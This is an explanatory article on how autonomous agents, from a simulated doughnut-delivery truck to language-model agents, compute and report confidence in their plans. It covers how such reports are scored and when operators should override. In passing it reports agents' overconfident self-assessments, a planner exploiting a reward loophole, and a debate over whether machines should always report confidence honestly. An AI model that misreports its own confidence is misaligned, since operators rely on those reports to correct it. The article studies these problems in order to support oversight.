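# Agents' confidence in their own plans: how it is computed and when an operator should override

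## What is an agent's confidence in its plan, and how is it scored?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, such as a delivery robot or a language model that edits and tests software. Many such agents can estimate how likely a plan is to work, and this estimate is roughly what engineers mean by the agent's confidence. The agent usually has a human supervisor, called the operator, who can stop it, correct it or do the task instead. The estimate that the operator sees, called the confidence report, may be most of the information they have when deciding whether to intervene.

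*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses a deliberately small example. A driverless truck has to carry doughnuts across a road network where a roaming motorcycle gang will steal the cargo if it meets the truck. Roadside sensors give hints about where the gang is. Some routes let the truck locate the gang first but take longer, while others are quick but risky. A human dispatcher, who knows little about the truck's software, decides before departure whether the delivery goes ahead.

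Other operators have more choices. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) describes operators who can accept the plan, ask for a new one, or switch off the autonomy and drive the machine by hand. Replacing or stopping the agent's plan is an override. An operator can err by relying on an agent beyond its abilities (misuse) or by leaving a capable one idle (disuse), so a confidence report that only makes people more cautious or more trusting does not necessarily help.

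### Four things "confidence" can mean

A dispatcher who sees "confidence: high" on the screen needs to know the success probability, which is the chance that the attempt reaches its goal, given the information available when the agent makes the estimate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) writes this probability for coding agents as P(agent succeeds on t | I), where t is the task and I is whatever the estimator can see at that moment, which may be the bug report, the code, a half-finished attempt or a finished fix. The probability applies to the whole trajectory, the full record of actions, observations and outcome.

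The screen might instead be showing a margin, which is how far the planner's best option beat the runner-up. A plan can win by a clear margin and still probably fail, as when a truck chooses a route with a 30% chance of arriving over one with a 10% chance.

A confidence score may also cover only the next step. Language models compute a probability for each fragment of text they produce, so this kind of confidence is easy to compute for anyone with access to those probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park et al., 2026) defines uncertainty separately for a single turn and for the whole trajectory, and the two can differ widely. If an agent takes twenty steps that are each 97% likely to be right, and its errors are independent and can't be repaired, the chance that every step is right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

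Errors are rarely independent, though, because each step builds on the last. If two steps are each right 90% of the time, both are right in 81% of attempts when their errors are independent, 90% when the errors always occur in the same attempts, and 80% when they never do. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows with its own counterexample that accurate probabilities for the steps do not guarantee an accurate probability for the trajectory.

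Finally, "confidence" can describe the quality of the search that produced the plan. The truck's planner looks for a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, and on a large road network it has to use an approximation. Israelsen and colleagues show a case in which every simulated delivery scored below zero because the planner had stopped before its policy settled. The forecast of failure was correct, but a dispatcher can't tell from a success probability alone whether the search is unfinished, which calls for more computing time, or the road network is impassable, which calls for cancelling the trip.

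### The best plan and a good plan

Planning algorithms rank options, so a best policy always exists, even when the problem is hopeless. In the truck example, the designers assign a reward of −100 for each time step on the road, −1,000 for capture and +1,000 for arrival. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest expected total, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the gang has parked on the only bridge, one of the routes is still the best available.

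The top-scoring plan need not even be the one most likely to arrive. Take two invented routes, leave out discounting, and charge the travel time in full whether or not the truck gets through:

- The short route takes 5 steps and arrives 80% of the time. It scores 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 500 = 100.
- The long route takes 12 steps and arrives 95% of the time. It scores 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 1,000 − 1,200 = −300.

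The short route scores 400 points higher, so the planner takes it. The planner is working correctly given the heavy penalty its designers put on time, but a dispatcher who cares mainly about the doughnuts would have chosen differently. Israelsen and colleagues call their reward values arbitrary.

An agent's best plan is a good one only if it meets a competency standard, the minimum outcome that the evaluator will accept. This standard has to come from outside the agent's ranking. If the dispatcher requires a 90% chance of arrival, the short route fails even though it ranks highest. If no route reaches 90%, a useful agent presents its best plan along with its low chance of arrival.

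### Before, during and after

The dispatcher can ask for an estimate before departure, to decide whether to send the truck. A second estimate makes sense if a road closes during the run, and a third afterward, to decide whether the hardware or software needs an upgrade. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* argues for the estimate during the run, because a supervisor who adjusts a robot's autonomy has to know how its competency may change during the mission, and an estimate made before departure can become outdated.

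With software, an estimate made after the work is done is still useful because the operator can reject the result. Kaddour and colleagues open with an example in which an engineer wants an agent to repair a login service. One assessor, which can read the code but not run or change it, gives a 72% chance of success. Another, watching the work in progress, gives 78%. A third reviews the finished fix and gives 92%, but the fix fails. All three run on the same underlying model as the agent doing the repair. Their estimates can reasonably differ because each assessor has different information. Having more information should help, but the reviewer's information includes a plausible-looking fix, which may raise its confidence even when the fix is wrong.

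An introspective measure is an estimate the agent makes from its internal states or its model of itself. An external measure comes from a separate instrument that observes the agent.

### Scoring ten plans

One outcome is rarely enough to show that a probability was wrong. The 80% estimate for the truck may have been right even though the truck was robbed. Scoring therefore needs a batch of attempts. The batch below is invented and small enough to check by hand. Four of its ten plans succeed, so the base rate, the share of all attempts that succeed, is 40%.

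| Plan | Outcome | Agent's report | Base-rate forecast | Agent's report, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | success | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | success | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | failure | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | failure | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | success | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| 7 | failure | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| 8 | failure | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| 9 | failure | 70% | 40% | 20% |
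| 10 | failure | 70% | 40% | 20% |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, 70% of the plans it rates at 70% succeed. This agent is poorly calibrated. Of the five plans it rated at 90%, three succeeded, a gap of 0.30. Of the five it rated at 70%, one succeeded, a gap of 0.50. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over these groups, called bins, weighted by each bin's share of the plans, which gives 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.40. A cruder measure subtracts the base rate from the average stated probability and also gives 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The two agree only because the agent is overconfident in both bins. If it had been overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, the errors would have offset each other in the cruder measure.

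Discrimination is the ability to rank attempts that succeed above attempts that fail. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random success has a higher score than a random failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The three successes at 90% each beat the four failures at 70%, for 12 wins, and tie with the two failures at 90%, for 6 ties. The success at 70% ties with the four failures at 70% and loses to the two at 90%, adding 4 ties and 2 losses. AUROC is therefore (12 + 10/2) / 24 = 17/24, or about 0.71. The agent's confidence is far too high, but it still helps identify which plans are more likely to fail.

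The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. The agent's score is (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.7²) / 10 = 3.70 / 10 = 0.37.

The forecaster that gives every plan 40% puts all ten plans in one bin. Since 40% of them succeed, its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every success ties with every failure. Its Brier score is (4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.24, much better than the agent's.

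| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Base-rate forecast | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Agent's report, rescaled | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The base-rate forecaster scores better than the agent on two of the three measures, but it can't help an operator choose which plans to stop because it gives every plan the same probability. Suppose the operator has time to take over five of the ten plans. Taking over the five in which the agent had 70% confidence catches four of the six failures and interrupts one plan that would have worked. With the base-rate forecast, the operator has to pick at random, which on average catches three failures and interrupts two plans that would have worked.

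The last column relabels the agent's reported confidence, changing 90% to 60% and 70% to 20%. The plans stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.20. These scores make the correction look better than it should, because it was fitted to the same ten outcomes used to score it. Poor calibration is often the easier fault to fix, because an operator with a record of past attempts can correct inflated numbers if the new tasks resemble the old ones. Relabelling cannot separate successes from failures that received the same number.

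Kaddour and colleagues found this in practice when they had GPT-5.2-Codex judge finished fixes on 100 programming tasks. They then applied Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits an S-shaped curve from stated to observed success, and ECE dropped from 0.42 to 0.01. The corrected reports were nearly perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC of the judgements was 0.58, so they were barely better than chance at telling a good fix from a bad one, which nobody could have seen from the ECE alone.

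The Brier score is harder to game because it is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true probability. If a plan succeeds with probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q = p. As Israelsen and colleagues are careful to note, the score does not measure skill at the task itself. A truck that the gang catches every time, and that always forecasts a 0% chance of success, earns a perfect Brier score.

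Averages over long runs can also be misleading. Lin and colleagues computed ECE for four models at checkpoints along agent trajectories of up to 50 steps. They found overconfidence late in the runs that did not show when they pooled all the checkpoints.

### Where the idea came from

The term "machine self-confidence" comes from research on unmanned vehicles. In 2015 Hutchins, Cummings, Draper and Hughes proposed that human experts rate in advance where each of a vehicle's capabilities might break down. They treated self-confidence as the agent's belief in its ability to meet mission goals, and designed a "Trust Annunciator Panel" to show it to the operator, according to *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022). Also in 2015, Kuter and Miller proposed a measure that didn't need hand-assigned ratings. It searched for contingencies that would threaten the plan,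 then tested whether the agent could repair the plan around them. Because it relied on fixed knowledge about the task, it suited only well-understood settings.

Several of these people organised a symposium on the subject in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2015. One goal was to establish formal, computable definitions of machine self-confidence, according to Ahmed, Bello and colleagues (2016) in *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports*. Participants also argued over whether a machine should always report its confidence honestly. Papers by Sweet and colleagues and by Aitken and colleagues followed in 2016. The second named five factors that an agent could assess in its own decision-making, which was the start of the framework later known as FaMSeC. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, explain that this approach was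 appealing because experts no longer had to assign a value for every scenario the machine might meet. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, gave a firmer definition of self-confidence as an agent's perceived ability to achieve its assigned goals after accounting for uncertainty about the world, its own state, and its own reasoning and execution.

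Researchers began asking this question about language-model agents later, largely through work on question answering. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues asked whether a model could predict which questions it would answer correctly, and called the predicted probability P(IK), for "probability that I know". Kaddour and colleagues extended it to P(IS), "probability that I succeed", for tasks that take many actions. Lin and colleagues found almost no work on agents before 2024 in the 120 core papers of their survey, and rapid growth into 2026. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) adapted three families of older methods to whole trajectories and tested them on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. They found that the adapted methods were often useful, but not consistently.

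## How does an agent with an explicit model of its task compute confidence?

The doughnut truck's software has a model of its job, made up of a map, probabilities for how the gang moves, and a score for each way the trip can go. It can use this model to simulate the delivery thousands of times before the truck leaves the depot. The best-developed confidence measures for robots with such a model summarise these simulated runs. To use one of these measures, an operator has to know which outcomes it counts as good and how closely the simulation matches the real road.

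### The task as a Markov decision process

Planners of this kind usually represent the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. The states are the possible situations. In the truck example, a state is the positions of the truck and the gang, so a map with 13 junctions has 13 × 13 = 169 states. The actions are the available moves, such as turning left or staying put. The transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action. In some of the simulations that Israelsen and colleagues ran, the truck had a 70% chance of reaching the junction it was steering towards and otherwise ended up at a different neighbouring one. The reward is a number given to each step, like the −100 for time on the road. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the truck's earlier route makes no difference.

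A solver is the algorithm that turns this model into a policy. Value iteration, a well-known solver, updates an estimate of how good each state is until the estimates stop changing. It finds the best policy, but it has to cover every state and action, which takes too long on large problems. Monte Carlo tree search, a common substitute, simulates possible futures from the current state up to a chosen depth and picks the action that does best in them.

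A delivery can fail because the task is hard, the solver found a poor policy, the model is wrong, or the rewards don't reflect what the dispatcher wants. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) assesses these causes separately and adds a factor for past experience. The table's examples are adapted from Israelsen and colleagues.

| Factor | What it assesses | When the truck's confidence should fall |
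|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the policy leads to acceptable outcomes | The dispatcher adds a distant stop or tightens the deadline |
| Solver quality | Whether a better solver would find a better policy | The tree search runs fewer simulations |
| Model quality | Whether the model matches the world | The model divides time and space more coarsely |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Whether the software translated the dispatcher's wishes correctly | The software has to infer the rewards from an unclear instruction |
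| Past experience | How similar tasks have gone | The truck has done badly on this road network before |

Israelsen and colleagues give full calculations for outcome assessment and solver quality. For the other three they offer mainly proposals.

### From simulated runs to an index

Outcome assessment has six steps:

1. Fix the policy that the truck will follow.
2. Simulate the delivery many times under that policy.
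3. Record the outcome of each run as a number z, where higher is better. Israelsen and colleagues use the total reward, without discounting.
4. Set z*, the minimum acceptable outcome. This is the competency standard.
5. Average the gains above the standard, counting runs below it as zero. This is the upper partial moment, UPM = E[max(z − z*, 0)]. Then average the shortfalls below the standard, counting runs above it as zero. This is the lower partial moment, LPM = E[max(z* − z, 0)].
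6. Combine the two into an index, I = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM).

The index is 1 when no run falls short of the standard and some exceed it. It is −1 when no run exceeds the standard and some fall short, and 0 when average gains and average shortfalls are equal.

The ratio UPM/LPM comes from finance, where analysts use it to judge investments by their gains and losses around a target. Israelsen and colleagues also considered cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people weigh uncertain gains and losses. Using it would have required estimating each user's attitudes to loss and probability, so they chose the simpler ratio.

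### Why the planner's own score won't do

The planner already computes a value function, the expected total reward from each state, so a designer could require that value to exceed some minimum. One problem is that the value is an average. Most operators would want to know whether a value of 10 means a guaranteed reward of 10 or an even chance of 25 or −5, and the average doesn't distinguish them.

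The scale of these values is also arbitrary. Doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy without changing which policy is best, so a value of 400 means little to anyone who didn't design the rewards. Designers often adjust rewards until the vehicle behaves well, so the numbers are a means of producing a policy rather than a measure of what the user cares about. Specifying a minimum value for every state would also be impractical, and most of those states may never come up.

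The index avoids some of this. The operator can change z* without computing a new policy, and doubling all the rewards along with z* leaves the index unchanged. But it keeps more of the average than its construction suggests. In any single run, the gain minus the shortfall is just z − z*, so UPM − LPM equals the mean outcome minus z*. UPM + LPM is the average distance from z*. The index can therefore be rewritten as:

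I = (mean outcome − z*) / (average distance from z*)

The sign of the index depends only on whether the average outcome beats the standard. The spread of outcomes affects how far the index lies from zero.

### Two plans, two misleading numbers

Israelsen and colleagues include a test case in which the outcome is equally likely to be +25 or −5, with z* = 0. The average gain is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the average shortfall is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The ratio is 5, and the index is 10/15, or about 0.67, although the probability of success is only 0.5.

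A hypothetical plan might gain 1 point 99% of the time and lose 50 points 1% of the time. Its average gain is 0.99 and its average shortfall is 0.50, so its index is 0.49/1.49, or about 0.33. That is half the index of the coin toss, even though this plan almost always succeeds.

Both numbers are correct. An index of 0.67 means that average gains are five times average shortfalls, which is attractive to a company that makes hundreds of deliveries and can absorb the failures, but much less useful to someone sending one irreplaceable load. The index of 0.33 reflects that a rare failure would be large enough to cancel about half of the expected gains, which the 99% success rate does not show. An operator who reads the index as a probability, or assumes that the plan with the higher index is more likely to work, may override the wrong plan.

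Different plans can also share an index. The last two rows below are invented to match the coin toss.

| Outcomes, with z* = 0 | Chance of success | UPM | LPM | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +25 at 50%, −5 at 50% | 50% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| +1 at 99%, −50 at 1% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| +1 at 99%, −19.8 at 1% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.198 | 0.67 |
| +95 at 5%, −1 at 95% | 5% | 4.75 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

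An index of 0.67 is therefore compatible with a 5%, 50% or 99% chance of success. Multiplying all the stakes by ten doesn't change the index either, so a plan with even odds of +250 or −50 also gets 0.67. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge both ambiguities. Every plan whose outcomes all lie above the standard gets an index of 1, whatever the margin.

Verbal labels can make this worse. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of labels in which an index above 0.5 means "very good" confidence and one between 0.2 and 0.5 means "good". It explains "very good" as a high certainty of achieving the outcome. Yet the coin toss would be labelled "very good", and the plan that works 99% of the time only "good".

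One remedy is to count how often runs beat the standard and ignore by how much. Israelsen and colleagues include this as a special case, called the Omega ratio. If p is the chance of beating the standard, the index becomes 2p − 1, which gives 0 for the coin toss and 0.98 for the 99% plan. An operator can recover the probability from this index, but it no longer shows that the rare failure loses 50 times as much as a success gains. Reporting the success probability and the size of a typical failure separately would provide both pieces of information. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (2022) partly does this, with a robot that simulates its task and reports the likelihood of success and the point at which failure is most probable.

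### When the standard hides a deadline

Israelsen and colleagues simulated a delivery problem 10,000 times, with a truck following an optimal policy to reach its goal before a gang caught it. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck arrived, and the confidence index was negative. No better policy existed for that model, so the low confidence reflected a hard task. The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations on each of three road networks. The index indicated no chance of success where capture was unavoidable, was low where few paths led to the goal, and was much higher where the truck had several escape routes.

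These results used z* = 0. With +1,000 for arrival and −100 for each step on the road, a safe delivery breaks even at ten steps, so the standard includes a deadline.

The two invented routes from the first section show how much this matters. The short route takes 5 steps and arrives 80% of the time, with a total reward of +500 on success and −1,500 on capture. Its UPM is 400 and its LPM is 300, so its index is 100/700, or about 0.14. The long route takes 12 steps and arrives 95% of the time, but its total is −200 even when it arrives, so every run falls below zero and the index is −1. A dispatcher who cares mainly about the doughnuts would see no confidence in the route more likely to deliver them. Israelsen and colleagues recognise this problem in their own example, where the index measures the truck's ability to arrive quickly when total reward is the outcome.

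### Outcomes in order of preference

Generalized outcome assessment (GOA) replaces rewards with outcomes that the operator can name. The operator sorts them into classes and ranks the classes from worst to best. For the truck, class 1 might be capture, class 2 a late arrival, and class 3 an arrival within ten steps. The standard z* is now the lowest acceptable class, and the two moments become sums over the probability P(z) of each class:

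- upper moment = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z), over classes at or above z*
- lower moment = Σ (z* − z) P(z), over classes below z*

The added 1 ensures that an outcome exactly at the standard counts as a success. Without it, such an outcome would contribute nothing to either sum.

If the dispatcher will accept a late arrival, z* = 2. The short route has an upper moment of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and a lower moment of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, for an index of 0.78. The long route has an upper moment of 0.95 and a lower moment of 0.05, for an index of 0.90. The safer route now scores higher, as this dispatcher would want. With only two classes, arrival and capture, the index again reduces to 2p − 1, which gives 0.60 for the short route and 0.90 for the long one.

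However, the result depends on the operator's choice of classes. Suppose a drone will land with either 49% or 39% of its battery left, with equal probability, and the standard is 40%. With a class for every percentage point, the upper moment is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the lower moment is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, giving an index of 0.82. With classes ten points wide, both moments are 0.5 and the index is 0, so the label for the same flight drops from "very good" to "fair". An operator should therefore choose the classes before looking at the result and use the same ones when comparing plans.

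Conlon and colleagues applied GOA to a small simulated aircraft with a wingspan of about 2.6 metres. It had 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as it could. The aircraft predicted its motion with a neural network, which the team had trained on 40,000 one-minute flights with random control inputs. Its planner used the network to test sequences of control inputs, executed the first input of the best sequence, and planned again a second later.

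This design has no fixed policy that an assessor can look up in a table. The team instead ran the whole cycle of planning and acting in a flight simulator, 25 times in calm air and 25 times in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. They then asked separate questions about the results:

| Standard | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Finish with at least 40% of the battery | very good | very bad |
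| Reach the first target within 20 seconds | very good | very good |
| Visit at least three targets | very good | fair |
| Visit at least four targets | very bad | very bad |

In calm air the aircraft visited three targets in almost every run, so the index was 1 when the standard was three targets and −1 when it was four. In the wind it visited 2.5 targets on average, with a range of zero to four. A single confidence level for the whole mission would have hidden that the wind was a far greater risk to the battery than to reaching the first target.

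The results show that the index responds sensibly to bad weather, but not whether its forecasts are accurate. The forecasts and the evidence that the aircraft did better in calm air came from the same simulated flights, and Conlon and colleagues leave tests on live aircraft to future work.

A small batch of simulations can reveal common problems, but it is poor evidence that rare ones are absent. If a plan has a 1% chance of disaster, 25 independent runs will contain no disaster about 78% of the time (0.99²⁵). In those cases, the plan with a 1% chance of losing 50 points would get an index of 1 instead of 0.33. Adding runs takes time. Simulating the flights took about 47 seconds on a laptop, while analysing them took less than a thousandth of a second.

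### Would a better solver find a better plan?

Outcome assessment takes the policy as given, so a low index may reflect an unfinished search rather than an impassable road network. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues introduced solver quality to address this. They borrowed the idea from empirical hardness models, which use a new problem's features to predict how long an algorithm will take to solve it.

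Israelsen and colleagues compare the agent's policy with that of a trusted solver rather than with the best possible policy, which the agent would use if it had it. The trusted solver needs more time or memory than the truck can spare, so designers run it in advance on a set of training problems. They then train a surrogate, a model that predicts the rewards the solver would obtain on a new problem. In the truck example, the surrogate consisted of two neural networks, one for the average reward and one for its spread, trained on 341 randomly generated road networks. Before a delivery, the truck simulates its own policy and compares the resulting rewards with the surrogate's prediction.

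The comparison uses the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. H alone can exaggerate a small difference. Suppose two policies earn average rewards of 1 and 2, with almost no spread. Their reward distributions barely overlap, so H is nearly 1. But if rewards on other deliveries range from −1,000 to 1,000, the gap between the averages is trivial. Israelsen and colleagues therefore multiply H by the square root of the gap divided by that range, which here is √(1/2,000), or about 0.02.

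They then add a sign to show which solver did better and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 2. A score of 1 means the truck's solver matches the trusted one, and lower scores mean it does worse. The printed formula subtracts the solvers' averages in the order that would reverse this scale, but the paper's explanation and numerical examples follow the direction given here, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign.

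The tests varied how many moves ahead the tree search looked. On a map with 13 junctions, searches six to ten moves deep performed about as well as the trusted solver, which looked nine moves ahead, while searches one to three moves deep did much worse. On a map with 45 junctions, the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, and only searches of 22 and 28 moves matched it. A ten-move search, which was adequate on the small map, performed very poorly on the large one. An operator who had watched the truck succeed on the small map would have had little reason to expect that drop.

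More computation does not always improve a policy, at least until there is enough of it. In one odd result on the large map, a search that looked one move ahead scored 0.83, better than searches that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the intermediate searches looked far enough ahead to avoid the gang but not far enough to find a way through, so the truck hesitated and accumulated time penalties.

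For these depth comparisons, the researchers ran the trusted solver directly. They used the surrogate in later experiments that varied how reliably the truck steered. A surrogate adds its own errors, and the method also describes each set of rewards by only its average and spread. Israelsen and colleagues concede that this description can fit poorly, because the truck's rewards tend to form two clusters, one for arrival and one for capture. How reassuring a score of 1 is also depends on how good the trusted solver is.

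If the agent's policy is poor, the outcome index is a bad guide to whether the task is achievable, but a low outcome index is no reason to doubt the solver-quality score. Operators should therefore see both measures together. In an online experiment, supervisors who received both reports completed more deliveries than the other groups.

### Checking the model during the run

Model quality should measure how well the agent's predictions match the world. Statisticians have standard ways to test this when the model is a simple table of probabilities and a record of past runs exists. A truck has no such record before its first delivery on a new road network. Testing is also harder when the model is a simulator or a neural network, a problem Israelsen and colleagues call an open challenge.

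*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* offers a partial solution for use during the run. Its algorithm, ET-GOA, works as follows:

1. Before departure, the robot simulates the task, reports a GOA score to the operator, and stores the predicted state for each moment of the run.
2. During the run, it compares each new observation with the stored prediction.
3. If the observation is too surprising, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current position, using whatever it has learned about the surroundings. It reports a new score and replaces the stored predictions.
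4. Otherwise it carries on and leaves the old score in place.

The comparison uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. It is near 1 for an expected observation and near 0 for a very unexpected one. If the predicted position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, an observation two metres from the mean has a surprise index of about 0.05. The robot calculates the index separately for each variable its designers chose to monitor and acts on the lowest value.

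The designers also set the threshold below which the robot reassesses. In simulation, the team sent a ground robot over an unexpected rough patch and then into an unexpected wall, and tried seven thresholds from 0 to 1. Higher thresholds kept the reported score more current but took more computing. Each surprise check took 0.003 seconds and each reassessment took about 46 seconds, so skipping unnecessary reassessments saved a lot of computing time. Some false alarms are unavoidable, because even if the model's prediction is exactly right, the surprise index for a given variable will fall below 0.05 by chance in 5% of checks.

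The team measured the accuracy of the robot's score by comparing it with the same GOA calculation repeated at every step. This shows how out of date the score became between reassessments, but not how often the robot reached its goal when it reported high confidence. Each GOA score also came from only ten simulated runs, so a 1% risk would appear in none of them about 90% of the time.

Tests on a real wheeled robot, with sandbags for the rough patch and a cardboard box for the wall, produced the same pattern of surprise. In ten further demonstrations, the box blocked the robot's path and the robot stopped. The gap between its actual and predicted positions then grew until it triggered a reassessment, and the robot reported "very bad confidence". The operator drove it around the box and handed back control. The robot then reassessed, reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip by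 itself. The operator was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism works but offer little evidence about how other operators would respond.

The wheeled robot could wait for its new score because it could stop safely. Conlon and colleagues point out that a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. For such vehicles, a reassessment that takes 46 seconds may finish after the decision it was supposed to inform. The trigger also misses any problem that doesn't show up in the monitored variables. If a robot tracks only its position, losing its cargo won't trigger a reassessment as long as it stays on the predicted path.

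### Intent and experience

Alignment with the user's intent is harder to calculate because it concerns choices that people make before the solver starts, such as a designer's decision about which features of the world to include in the model. These choices don't produce numbers to compare with a standard, as solvers and simulations do.

Israelsen and colleagues divide the problem into correctness and coverage. Correctness is whether the rewards rank outcomes as the user would. Existing methods that infer a person's preferences from their behaviour could help check this. Coverage is whether the model includes everything that matters to the user. If the dispatcher wants the truck to avoid potholes but the model doesn't include potholes, adjusting the existing rewards can't express that wish. The researchers know of no technique for measuring coverage. It is hard to measure partly because many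 different models can describe the same task equally well, so a test can't simply compare the agent's model with a single correct one.

An agent should be able to adjust its confidence using its own past experience and that of similar machines. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices might lead the gang to abandon each chase after a fixed number of steps, or to wait in ambush where escape is difficult. The truck's model includes neither strategy, but both might appear in another delivery company's records. To use those records, the truck would need a rule for deciding which past deliveries resemble the next one and how much weight to give them. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a learned model might do this but don't build one.

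Three of FaMSeC's five factors are unfinished, so an overall score is still hypothetical. Israelsen and colleagues suggest showing all five factors side by side or reporting the lowest. An average would be risky because high scores on four factors could hide a failure on the fifth. Until the missing factors exist, a high outcome index means only that the plan works in the agent's model, and running more simulations will not correct a wrong model.

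### Checking assumptions instead of outcomes

Another approach is to check the assumptions of the robot's designers directly. The truck's software might assume that the truck fits on every road, that it can drive over ordinary potholes, and that the roadside sensors can locate the gang accurately. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, presents a method for designing robots that evaluate their own performance before, during and after a task. Israelsen and colleagues describe assumption-alignment tracking as a set of yes-or-no checks on whether the assumptions essential to the task hold while the robot operates.

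If a sensor fails but the simulator still assumes that it works, the simulated deliveries will keep succeeding. Checking the sensor would catch the fault without simulating any deliveries.

Israelsen and colleagues raise several objections to tracking assumptions. A complex robot relies on a huge number of them, and checking them all could take more computing than planning the task. Designers can't know in advance which assumptions will matter, or list every way they might fail. A plan can also succeed after an assumption fails, as when the truck gets through because the gang's motorcycles break down. And a planner can behave badly without violating any assumption, by finding a loophole in its rewards. The researchers present their own approach as a complement to tracking, and the objections support that view. Simulation estimates the combined effect of everything in the model, while assumption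 checks can show that part of the model no longer applies.

The event-triggered paper similarly faults an earlier system, which monitors design assumptions, for giving a snapshot of the robot's condition without predicting whether the task will succeed. In later work, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) describes assumption-alignment tracking as a way to estimate the probability that the robot will complete its task. An operator can check a stated probability against results more easily than an index that combines the chance of success with the size of that success. The paper adds a second assessment, which estimates whether the first prediction is correct. If the robot predicts success but the second assessment indicates that the prediction is unreliable, the operator has a reason to inspect the plan before letting it run.

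## How is confidence computed for an agent built on a language model?

Unlike the doughnut truck, an agent built on a language model usually has no explicit model of its task. Suppose a passenger asks an airline's customer-service agent to move a flight. The language model reads the conversation so far and writes the next action, such as a question to the passenger or a command to the booking system. It has no explicit table of how the passenger or the system will respond, so the operator has no simulator to run.

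The operator could instead run the real agent several times, but each run costs money, and Oh and colleagues point out that such agents make bookings, change databases and issue commands that nobody can undo. A test copy of the booking system would remove the danger, but when a practice run ends with "your flight has been moved", someone still has to check that it was the right flight. The truck's simulator, by contrast, records whether each delivery arrived. Repeated runs give a success rate only where an automatic check exists, such as a full set of tests for a piece of software.

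A second language model might stand in for the missing simulator by predicting the replies. Oh and colleagues see some promise in this. But when they had an agent's model estimate how predictable a simulated customer's messages were, its estimates differed markedly from those of the model that had written the messages.

Most methods therefore work from the agent's output, its internal numbers, or extra samples of its behaviour.

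| Method | Input | Access needed | Extra cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The transcript | Text only | One short question |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each fragment of text | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Agreement among samples | Several runs of the same task | Text, and an environment that can be reset | Several full runs |
| Propagation across steps | The uncertainty at each step, often from repeated sampling | Usually token probabilities | Up to many samples at every step |
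| Trajectory calibrator | Token probabilities from a finished run | Token probabilities and labelled past attempts | Milliseconds |
| Activation probe | The numbers inside the model as it works | The model's internals and labelled past attempts | Almost none, if live use works as intended |

### Asking the agent

Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes out when asked. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used the agent's final prompt to ask for its confidence as a percentage, and a program then extracted the number. Bouchard and Chauhan waited until the work was done, then gave their model the transcript up to the agent's last action, along with the agent's rules and tools. The model judged whether the attempt had succeeded and gave the probability that this verdict was right. A "no" at 80% became a success probability of 20%.

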